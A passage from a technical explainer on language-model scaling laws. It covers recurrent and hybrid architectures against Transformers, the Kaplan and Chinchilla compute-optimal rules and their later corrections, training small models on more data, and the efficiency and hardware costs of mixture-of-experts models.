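Linear recurrent networks also use keys and values, an idea taken from attention. The network stores each token's value under its key in a table of numbers, called the state, and uses a later token's query to retrieve information from it. The table has a fixed size, however, and Merrill and colleagues note that even these networks have trouble copying text and recalling details from it.

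*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that has no attention layers. Its 672 training runs covered models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets of 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This range includes the 2023 budget that required so much extrapolation in the earlier experiment. At every budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2.

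The slopes were also nearly equal, with exponents of 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the Transformer. (These are lower than the exponents in the table above partly because Beck and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss.) The Transformer's exponent was higher than xLSTM's by about 6% at most, whereas the 2017-style Transformer's was a third higher than the old LSTM's.

Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTM does better because it uses less arithmetic to relate tokens to one another. When they split each compute budget optimally between model size and data, xLSTMs and Transformers with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. But an xLSTM of a given size takes less compute to train, so the same budget can train a larger one. Most of the runs used contexts of 8,192 tokens, where attention requires a lot of compute, though xLSTM also did better at 2,048.

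Some of the researchers work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and they compared only losses and running speeds. They did not test recall over long texts, where a fixed-size state is most likely to be a weakness. Still, the result is strong evidence that a recurrent network need not have the shallow slope of the 2017 LSTM. xLSTM replaces attention but keeps much of the Transformer's structure, including the feedforward layers that process each token separately, so some of the original gain may have come from those parts.

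*ParaRNN* (2025) tests networks closer to the original LSTM. It introduces a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel and applies it to variants of the LSTM and the GRU, a similar but simpler network. At 400 million to 7 billion parameters, both variants were competitive with Mamba2, a linear recurrent network, and all three often outperformed the Transformer on benchmarks.

The largest of these models trained on 138 billion tokens, using about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At that budget, the trend lines from the small-scale experiment predict that an LSTM needs nearly 200 times as much compute as a 2017-style Transformer. The new networks make it hard to believe that attention alone accounts for such a large gain, although they do not refute the prediction for a 2017 LSTM, because their design is different.

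### Combining recurrence with attention

Some developers now build hybrid models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, that contain both recurrent and attention layers. Merrill and colleagues compared a Transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They trained each design on the same data at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and with five amounts of data at each size.

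The scaling exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable. With the same exponents for all three, the hybrid's data coefficient (the B in the Chinchilla formula) was 83.7, compared with 94.9 for the Transformer. At an exponent of 0.22, that reduction has the same effect as training on about 1.8 times as much data.

A larger test gave a similar result. A 7-billion-parameter hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3, a Transformer of nearly the same size, with 35% fewer training tokens. It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. These are reductions of about 1.5-fold and 2-fold.

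The researchers also project that the hybrid's token savings will grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection is much less certain because it allows the exponents to differ between designs, and the data are too noisy to show that they do.

Merrill and colleagues also propose a theory of why the slopes should be alike. They treat language modelling as a very large number of small tasks, a few common and most rare, which a model learns one by one. In this theory, the scaling exponent depends on how quickly the tasks become rarer, which is a property of the text. A better network design can handle more of the tasks, which changes the coefficients but not the exponent.

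If the theory also holds for the old LSTM, the LSTM's shallow slope needs another explanation, such as poor tuning. But the theory assumes that a design fails at the same share of common tasks as of rare ones. If the LSTM failed mainly at rare tasks, such as linking distant parts of a text, those failures could make its slope shallower.

It is also unclear whether hybrids only learn faster or can reach a loss that Transformers cannot. In one fit in *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), the Transformer's irreducible loss was 1.82, nearly the same as the hybrids', which implies that it would catch up given unlimited data. In another of the paper's fits, the Transformer's irreducible loss was 0.64, the highest of the designs compared. Because the estimates vary this much, they are weak evidence about the limits of either design.

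Attention still seems to be useful in some layers. In the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, the purely recurrent network needed about 1.2 times as much data as the Transformer at 1 billion parameters, while the hybrid needed less. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 with the same method of extending the context.

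These differences are small beside the 230-fold or 1,400-fold gain over the LSTM of 2017. That gain would be much smaller over a better recurrent network. Compared with xLSTM, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain would be below 1.

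## Balancing model size against training data

A developer training a Transformer must decide how large to make it and how much text to train it on. Under the rule C = 6 × N × D, a fixed compute budget trains a larger model on fewer tokens. A budget of 6 × 10^21 FLOP can train 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, 10 billion on 100 billion, or 100 billion on 10 billion. The smallest model has too few parameters to capture the patterns in so much text, and the largest is trained on too little text to make use of its size. Researchers published a rule for the best balance in 2020 and a very different one in 2022. If the later rule is right, following the earlier one with a large budget wastes most of the compute.

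### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The 2020 rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and is known as Kaplan scaling, after the paper's first author. Under this rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is the training compute. A developer with 1,000 times the compute should use about 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as many tokens. The researchers found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given loss, so they recommended training very large models and stopping well before the loss levelled off.

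Over the next two years, developers built much larger models but used about the same amount of training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, each roughly with the square root of training compute. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer should use about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many tokens, which keeps the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about 1.

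### Three ways to estimate the best balance

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 compute budgets, they noted which size had the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50.
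2. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied the model size within each. The loss fell and then rose again as the models got larger, so they fitted a parabola and took its lowest point. The best size grew as C^0.49.
3. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs. This gave a best size that grows as C^0.46.

The third method also shows why model size and training data need to be balanced. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, the part of the loss due to limited size (A/N^α) is 0.052, and the part due to limited data (B/D^β) is 0.251. Adding 1% more parameters would have lowered Gopher's loss by about 0.0002, while adding 1% more data would have lowered it by about 0.0007. Either change requires 1% more compute, so adding data would have lowered the loss about four times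 as much for the same compute.

A developer should keep moving compute from parameters to data until the two purchases are equally good. This happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this condition with C = 6 × N × D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and parameters and data grow in proportion. The Chinchilla rule therefore reflects the finding that the two parts of the loss shrink at similar rates.

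To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.247, with 0.083 from the model size term and 0.163 from the data term, compared with 0.303 for Gopher. Chinchilla also did better in practice, scoring 67.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

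The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of text. A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size they derived from the Kaplan rule, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model had the lower loss. But Chinchilla and Gopher are the paper's only comparable pair at large scale. The paper's curves also bend slightly at high compute budgets, which suggests that the best large models may be even smaller than it recommends.

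### Why the Kaplan rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. The 2020 study planned this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens, then estimated the results of shorter runs from losses measured much earlier in those runs, when the learning rate was still high. Shorter runs would have reached lower losses with a decline planned for their own length, so the study may have undervalued training on smaller amounts of data.

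Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and found that it explains little. They reproduced the Kaplan result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one part of the method at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Method | Exponent for the best model size |
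|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the decline in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The first exponent is higher than 0.73 because the 2020 study reached 0.73 by adjusting its original result, 0.88, for the effect of batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. When Porian and colleagues made a similar adjustment, they got 0.72.

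The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for most of the arithmetic in the smallest models but only a small part in large ones. Leaving this layer out of the count made small models look much smaller than they were, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really does.

Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 study used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than an entire efficient run for some small models. Those models needed extra data just to finish warmup. At larger budgets the warmup no longer mattered, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

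The remaining error came from using one batch size for all models. Each batch held about half a million tokens, so the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps, too few to train well. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and another optimizer setting for each model size, they got the Chinchilla exponent even without lowering the learning rate during training.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The 2020 study excluded embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, from its parameter counts. The 2024 paper assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and simulated models in the 2020 study's size range. Excluding embeddings from the simulated models' parameter counts raised the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million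 parameters, gave an exponent of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not.

The two explanations overlap but differ on how much the counting error explains. Porian and colleagues point out that the other paper did not identify the warmup problem and so reproduced an exponent close to the adjusted 0.73 rather than the original 0.88. Their evidence is stronger on this point because their experiments used about 1,000 times as much compute. The papers agree that the way the 2020 study measured small models distorted the trend.

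These errors matter for the LSTM comparison too, because it also extends slopes measured on very small networks. Gundlach and colleagues avoided two of them by measuring the arithmetic of the whole network and making the warmup a fixed share of each run. Their slopes could still be wrong for large networks, as the Kaplan rule was despite fitting small models closely.

### What the replication changed

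The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter at large compute budgets, while the other two methods implied about 20, which was also roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the original results, which they recovered from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph.

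Their constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These give a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other methods. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the original β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper had also raised the estimated loss due to limited data by about 13% for a typical dataset.

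The early stop also explains why the original paper reported such a narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. The uncertainty grows when the fit is extrapolated to larger budgets, and at 10^26 FLOP or more it is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

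The replication therefore supports the Chinchilla rule but changes the formula behind it. This affects the estimated saving, because the original constants overestimate how much extra data improves a model, and so how much training on too little data harms it.

### How much compute the Kaplan rule wastes

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste by assuming that the original Chinchilla formula is correct and that a developer follows the Kaplan rule exactly. For a budget of C FLOP, the rule prescribes

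N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

Putting these into the loss formula gives the reducible loss the developer would reach:

R = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

A developer with the best balance of model size and training data needs only 5.4 × 10^19 / R^6.51 FLOP to reach the same loss. Dividing C by this amount gives the compute-equivalent gain from rebalancing.

Under the Kaplan rule, the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. Its reducible loss would be 0.526, with 0.093 due to limited model size and 0.433 due to limited data. A well-balanced model needs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP to match that loss, which is 3.7 times less compute.

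The gain is almost exactly 1 at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules agree, and rises to 1.8 at 10^21 and 18 at 10^24. It grows because the Kaplan rule adds data so slowly that the part of the loss due to limited data falls only as C^(−0.076), while the whole reducible loss of a balanced model falls as C^(−0.154).

Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler approximation for large budgets, 6.13 × 10^(−12) × C^0.508, which ignores the part of the loss due to limited model size. That part is only about 9% of the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP, but ignoring it lowers the estimated gain from 18 to 9.5, so the full expression is safer to use.

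With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain for 2023 falls from 3.7 to 2.4, and the gain at 10^24 FLOP falls from 18 to 7.8. The model size that the Kaplan rule recommends is also uncertain. At 10^21 FLOP, the version above gives 7.7 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues took the rule to recommend 4.68 billion. With the smaller model and the original constants, the gain at that budget is 1.3 instead of 1.8.

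### The waste in real models

These figures assume that a developer follows the rule exactly, which can be misleading, as GPT-3 shows. Training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. With the same budget, a developer following the Kaplan rule would train about 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 11 times as much compute as necessary.

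OpenAI's GPT-3 has a reducible loss, the part that more parameters or data could remove, of 0.312. Of this, 0.061 comes from its limited number of parameters and 0.251 from its limited training data. A model with a better balance between the two could reach the same loss with about 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The same calculation for two later models gives similar results. In the table, the figures in brackets use the refitted constants:

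| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Waste under the Kaplan rule | Waste as built |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 11 times (5.5) | 3.0 times (1.6) |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 13 times (6.3) | 3.9 times (2.0) |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 | 17 times (7.4) | 6.3 times (2.9) |

All three models were smaller than the rule prescribed and had more data, so they wasted much less compute. The 2020 paper had noted that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than the rule advises, because of hardware limits. The refitted constants are better, so the waste was probably about 1.6-fold to 3-fold. That is less than the 4-fold saving Ho and colleagues calculated at PaLM's scale, which also assumed that the developer followed the Kaplan rule.

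How much credit rebalancing deserves therefore depends on what developers would otherwise have done. A developer who already used 20 tokens per parameter, for example, gained nothing from the Chinchilla paper. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule, if any, the developers followed.

Rebalancing differs from a better network design. Its gain grows with compute only because the mistaken rule gets worse as budgets increase. Once a developer has the right balance, a larger budget brings no further saving from rebalancing.

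The same issue affects the comparison with LSTMs. The Kaplan rule's penalty reduces the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to the Transformer, while their LSTM was already well balanced. Rebalancing only removes that penalty, so if developers had balanced their Transformers correctly from the start, the combined gain would be the same but credited entirely to the Transformer.

### Training small models for longer

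Since 2023 many developers have deliberately used far more training data than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports 143 tokens per parameter for the first generation of Meta's small Llama models, 286 for the second and 1,875 for the third. According to the survey, a ratio of 20 is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed training budget.

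Developers also have to pay for running the model after training. Processing one token takes about 2 × N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it. If users will process T tokens in total, the cost to minimise is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

The more text a model will process after training, the more compute is saved by training a smaller model for longer. Porian and colleagues cite a study by Sardana and Frankle, who included the compute needed to run the model and found that the best model is smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

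The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the refitted formula, a model with about 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with 640 billion tokens and only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta therefore used about 5.5 times as much training compute as that loss required, in exchange for a smaller model. The same formula gives roughly the same excess for following the Kaplan rule at GPT-3's compute budget.

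In return, the model needs less than a quarter of the compute for each token it processes. This saves about 5 × 10^10 operations per token, which offsets the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. A popular model can easily process that much text. A smaller model also fits on cheaper hardware, which this calculation leaves out.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Llama's data and training recipe differ from Chinchilla's, and its 15 trillion training tokens are 30 times more than were used in any run behind the formula. With the original constants, the extra training compute is only 2-fold. Both estimates still show an increase, so by any measure of progress based on training compute alone, a developer who makes a model cheaper to use in this way will appear to have become less efficient at training.

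### Recent tests of the rule

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts and found that they differed by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same network designs. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, the best ratio was about 20 training tokens per parameter each time.

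They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it nearly constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio rise or fall with compute. A fixed amount matters more for a small model than for a large one, which is also why leaving out embeddings skewed the 2020 study's results.

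This is good evidence that the rule does not depend on a bookkeeping error, but the analysis used the original training runs. New runs give somewhat different ratios. On RefinedWeb, Porian and colleagues found the best ratio to be 14 to 16 tokens per parameter. They also describe earlier work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best balance depended on the dataset, with higher-quality text favouring larger models and less data. Another group found that its models did best with more data than the Chinchilla rule implies. A ratio of 20 is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the best value is likely to vary with a developer's data and methods.

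Two papers from 2026 raise doubts about the formula, especially for models with unusual ratios of training tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio and used them to predict losses at other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in those losses and the 2020 formula explained 50%. A developer who wants to predict the loss of a heavily trained small model should therefore include such models in the runs used to fit the formula.

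*Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula for how model size and data jointly affect the loss. On one large set of training runs, its error in predicting loss was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's for larger models and less than half for larger datasets. The two formulas were about equally accurate for the most distant predictions.

Moderate errors in the ratio waste little compute. According to the refitted formula, a developer who uses half the best number of parameters and twice the best number of tokens, a ratio off by a factor of four, wastes only about 16% of the training compute. The Kaplan rule wasted so much because its error grew with the compute budget. At GPT-3's scale, it prescribed 0.2 tokens per parameter, about a hundredth of the best ratio.

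## Mixture-of-experts models

Doubling the parameters of a dense model roughly doubles the compute it needs for each token. A mixture-of-experts model can grow much larger with little extra compute per token, because it uses only some of its parameters on each one. Estimates of how much training compute this saves range from 2-fold to more than 20-fold. The estimates vary because researchers tested different designs, tuned them differently and held different resources equal in their comparisons.

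### How a mixture divides the work

Most of a Transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers. A mixture replaces each of these layers with a set of separate networks, known as experts, and adds a small router that chooses between them. For each token:

1. The router calculates a score for every expert.
2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token, while the others do nothing.
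4. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

The router learns to choose experts as the rest of the network trains. Developers do not assign subjects to experts, and *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li et al., 2025) notes that even the best mixtures show no clear specialisation.

A mixture therefore has two parameter counts. The total includes every expert, and determines how much the model can store. The active parameters are the ones that process a given token, and they determine the compute:

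C = 6 × N_active × D

A mixture-of-experts layer matches the compute of a dense layer when the experts its router selects add up to the dense layer's size, for example four experts that are each a quarter of that size. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out that experts beyond those selected add almost no arithmetic, though each takes up memory.

### The parameters of a current model

Beam, an open-weight model from 2026, shows how much the two counts can differ. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 49 of its 52 layers contain experts. Each of these layers has 256 experts, and the router selects 8 of them. Each expert has three grids of 5,120 × 2,560 numbers, or 39.3 million parameters in total.

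| Part of Beam | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 493 billion | 15.4 billion |
| Everything else | about 8 billion | about 8 billion |
| Whole model | 501.3 billion | 23.4 billion |

Training Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × (2.34 × 10^10) × (2.38 × 10^13)). A dense model with 501.3 billion parameters would need 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same text, about 21 times as much.

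That ratio is not the compute-equivalent gain, because the dense model would probably reach a lower loss. On the same data, the gain would be 21 if Beam matched a dense model of its full size, and 1 if it did no better than a dense model with 23.4 billion parameters. To find where a mixture's gain falls between these extremes, researchers have to train both kinds of model and compare their losses.

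### Estimates from 2-fold to 20-fold

Gundlach and colleagues did not run this comparison, because routing is difficult to set up and measure in very small models. Based on five earlier papers, they assumed a twofold gain at every compute budget. One of these papers, on image models, reported slightly less than a twofold gain, and another implied much less. A third reported more but did not compare models at equal compute. The five also include the paper by Li and colleagues, which holds the total number of parameters equal as well.

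Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) made the 20-fold estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Each mixture-of-experts model used 1/64 of its expert parameters on each token, so even the largest had only about 86 million active parameters. No run can have used much more than 10^20 FLOP.

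The researchers also varied the granularity, G, which is how many times smaller an expert is than a dense feed-forward layer. At a granularity of 16, each layer has 1,024 small experts and the router selects 16. Splitting the experts in this way leaves the number of active parameters unchanged, but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. The fitted laws for mixtures and dense Transformers were

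L_mixture = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

L_dense = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

where N is the total number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For a budget of 1.93 × 10^20 FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues recommend a mixture with 1 billion active parameters, trained on 28.9 billion tokens, and predict a loss of 2.491. By the second formula, the cheapest dense model with that loss has about 3.7 billion parameters and trains on 162 billion tokens. It needs 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 19 times as much.

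They also predict a gain of more than 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP, five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. The published constants, which are rounded, give a gain of only about 30-fold at that scale, so the prediction is sensitive to small changes in the fit.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, estimated that mixture-of-experts models train about 7 times as efficiently as dense models at 10^22 FLOP. The researchers, from the Chinese company Ant Group, which develops the Ling models, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. Their main comparisons used budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Before making these comparisons, they worked out how to set the learning rate, the batch size and the balance between model size and data separately for each type of model.

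Their formula predicts the gain directly:

gain = (A + 0.0163)^x

x = 1.23 − 0.0761 × log10(C) − 0.117 × log2(G) + 0.0167 × (log2(G))²

Here A is the share of experts that are active. Tian and colleagues define G so that their experts are half the size of Krajewski's at the same G. With 3.1% of the experts active, a granularity of 12 and 10^22 FLOP, x is about −0.65, so the gain is 0.047^(−0.65), or 7.2.

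To check the prediction, they trained a mixture called Ling-mini-beta and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture had 17.5 billion parameters, but only 0.85 billion were active. The dense model had 6.1 billion, all active, so it used 7.2 times as much compute. The mixture scored slightly higher on average across the benchmarks (45.5 compared with 44.0) but much lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 compared with 48.0).

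The evidence on loss is less clear. The paper describes the mixture's final loss as lower in one place and nearly matching in another, with a gap of about 0.01. If the mixture's loss was 0.01 higher, the gain would be only about 6-fold under the refitted Chinchilla formula. This comparison is still the most direct evidence for a large gain, because it uses two real models at a substantial scale.

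### Why the estimates differ

Tian and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower than Krajewski's: a different definition of granularity, a larger share of active experts, and better tuning. The first two can be checked with their formula. For a mixture with Krajewski's expert size and one in 64 experts active, it predicts a gain of about 5.5 at 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4.6 for their preferred design. These two differences therefore fall far short of explaining a gain of 20.

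The remaining explanation is tuning, along with differences in data and the fitted curves. According to Tian and colleagues, the earlier study used the same training settings for all its experiments. Under that study's dense scaling law, if a dense model had 8% more reducible loss than necessary, a 5.5-fold gain would look like a 20-fold one. The 7-fold estimate is more reliable because the researchers tuned both kinds of model and then tested a prediction at a larger budget.

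The 2-fold assumption partly reflects older designs. Early mixtures usually had experts as large as a dense feed-forward layer. In Krajewski's formula, using experts of that size roughly halves the gain at 10^20 FLOP. Tian's formula gives them a gain of only 2.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP, though this extrapolates beyond the tested range. A 2-fold gain may therefore be reasonable for many mixtures built before 2024, but it is too low for a well-designed recent one.

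### Growth with compute and with more experts

Both scaling studies found that the gain increases with the training budget. In Tian's formula, the preferred design reduces the compute needed 2.9-fold at 10^18 FLOP, 7.2-fold at 10^22 and, if the trend continues, 11.5-fold at 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26%, much less than it raises the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

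Forethought cites both studies as evidence that the gains from mixture-of-experts models depend on scale and that the 2-fold figure is too low. Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gains from newer ways of scaling the number of experts might depend on compute, but treat these methods as outside the period they studied. Replacing the 2-fold figure with a 7-fold one would multiply their estimated total by 3.5.

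Clark and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens and predicted that dense models would overtake mixtures at around a trillion parameters. Krajewski and Tian both attribute this prediction to the fixed amount of data, which left large mixtures undertrained. At 10^22 FLOP, a mixture should be trained on about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense model with the same compute, according to Tian's fits. Clark's result could still be relevant to a developer who runs out of training text.

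The gain also increases with the number of experts if the compute per token stays the same. Tian and colleagues increased the number of experts in each layer from 2 to 256 without changing how many were active, and the loss fell at every compute budget they tried. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 384 experts per layer, of which the router selects 8.

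The returns diminish, however. The constant 0.0163 in Tian's formula limits the gain at 10^22 FLOP to about 14-fold, however small the active share becomes. Li and colleagues also cite a 2022 review that found little benefit from adding experts beyond about 256.

### Equal memory and equal data

The large estimates come from comparisons in which the mixture has many more total parameters than the dense model. Ling-mini-beta, for example, had almost three times as many. Li and colleagues tested whether a mixture could still do better than a dense model with the same total parameters, training compute and data. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion.

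In the first comparison, the mixture-of-experts and dense models had equal parameters and compute, but the mixtures trained on more text. The mixtures worked best with about 20% of their parameters active. At the 2-billion-parameter scale, they outperformed the dense model with 15% to 48% active and did worse outside that range.

This is consistent with the finding that more experts always help. If the total number of parameters is fixed, activating a smaller share of them leaves a smaller network to process each token. In Tian's experiments, the active network stayed the same size, and the extra experts made the whole model larger.

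The saving is much smaller when the mixture and the dense model have the same total number of parameters. The best 2-billion-parameter mixture's error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model trained with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two suggests that the mixture matches a dense model trained with about 1.4 times its compute. The 7-billion-parameter mixture did better on benchmarks, beating a dense model trained with 1.9 times its compute on 12 of 16 tests.

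*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also supports an advantage for mixture-of-experts models at equal memory. Li and colleagues describe the paper as finding that a sufficiently large one, trained on more tokens, outperforms a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

At the best active share, the 2-billion-parameter mixture needed 4.6 times as much text as the dense model, which is a serious limitation. Li and colleagues therefore tried training mixtures on repeated passes through the smaller dataset. The loss increased only slightly, and the mixtures still outperformed dense models trained with equal compute. The effect on knowledge was larger. The 7-billion-parameter mixture's score on MMLU fell from 32.9 to 24.6, about the score expected from guessing. For the 7-billion-parameter models, more than two passes through the text consistently made results worse.

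*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures overfit more than dense models when they train on repeated data, meaning they learn more from the training text that does not carry over to new text. The problem already matters for large models. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were distinct, so it trained on each one 1.7 times on average. A shortage of new text could therefore reduce the gain from mixtures, which would otherwise grow with larger compute budgets.

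### Costs that a FLOP count leaves out

A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts in memory, including those that are inactive on a given token. At two bytes per parameter, Beam's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, compared with 47 for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Training takes several times more memory, because the system also stores gradients and optimizer state for every parameter. Developers without large clusters may be unable to use such a model even if they could pay for the computation.

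Because the experts do not fit on one chip, developers spread them across many. The system must send each token's data to the chips that hold its selected experts, then send the results back. This takes time but adds almost nothing to the FLOP count. With many small experts, each may also receive too few tokens at once to use its chip fully.

Mixture-of-experts models tend to use a smaller share of their chips' peak speed than dense models do. Beam's training run, on 6,144 Nvidia chips, achieved 21% of peak speed. Partly to allow for this difference, Li and colleagues trained dense models with about twice the compute of their mixtures. If a mixture uses half as much of its chips' peak speed as a dense model does, a 7-fold saving in FLOPs becomes a 3.5-fold saving in chip time.

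Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), of Amazon, show in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* how these costs change the best design. They fitted a scaling law to mixtures with up to 79 billion total parameters and combined it with a model of how fast a real cluster could train them. When they considered only FLOPs, the predicted loss kept falling as the designs became sparser, up to the sparsest they allowed, in which 98.5% of the parameters were inactive on each token.

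They then gave the model a fixed hardware budget of five days on four machines with Nvidia B200 chips. Designs with more than 96% of their parameters inactive used the chips too inefficiently to complete the planned number of FLOPs in time. The best design for the cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design. By the Chinchilla formula, reducing loss by that much at this budget would otherwise take roughly 1.5 times the compute. Test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that the model with the lowest loss for a given number of FLOPs may not have the lowest loss for a given amount of hardware time.

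Load balancing is another difficulty. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the other chips have to wait. Experts that receive too few tokens also learn little. Reflection AI dealt with this in Beam by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. The training system raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. The bias affects which experts the router selects, but not how much weight their outputs get.

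Reflection AI gradually reduced the size of these adjustments to zero because constant corrections seemed to disturb the routing late in training. By the end, the busiest expert in each layer received on average only 4% more tokens than under an even split.

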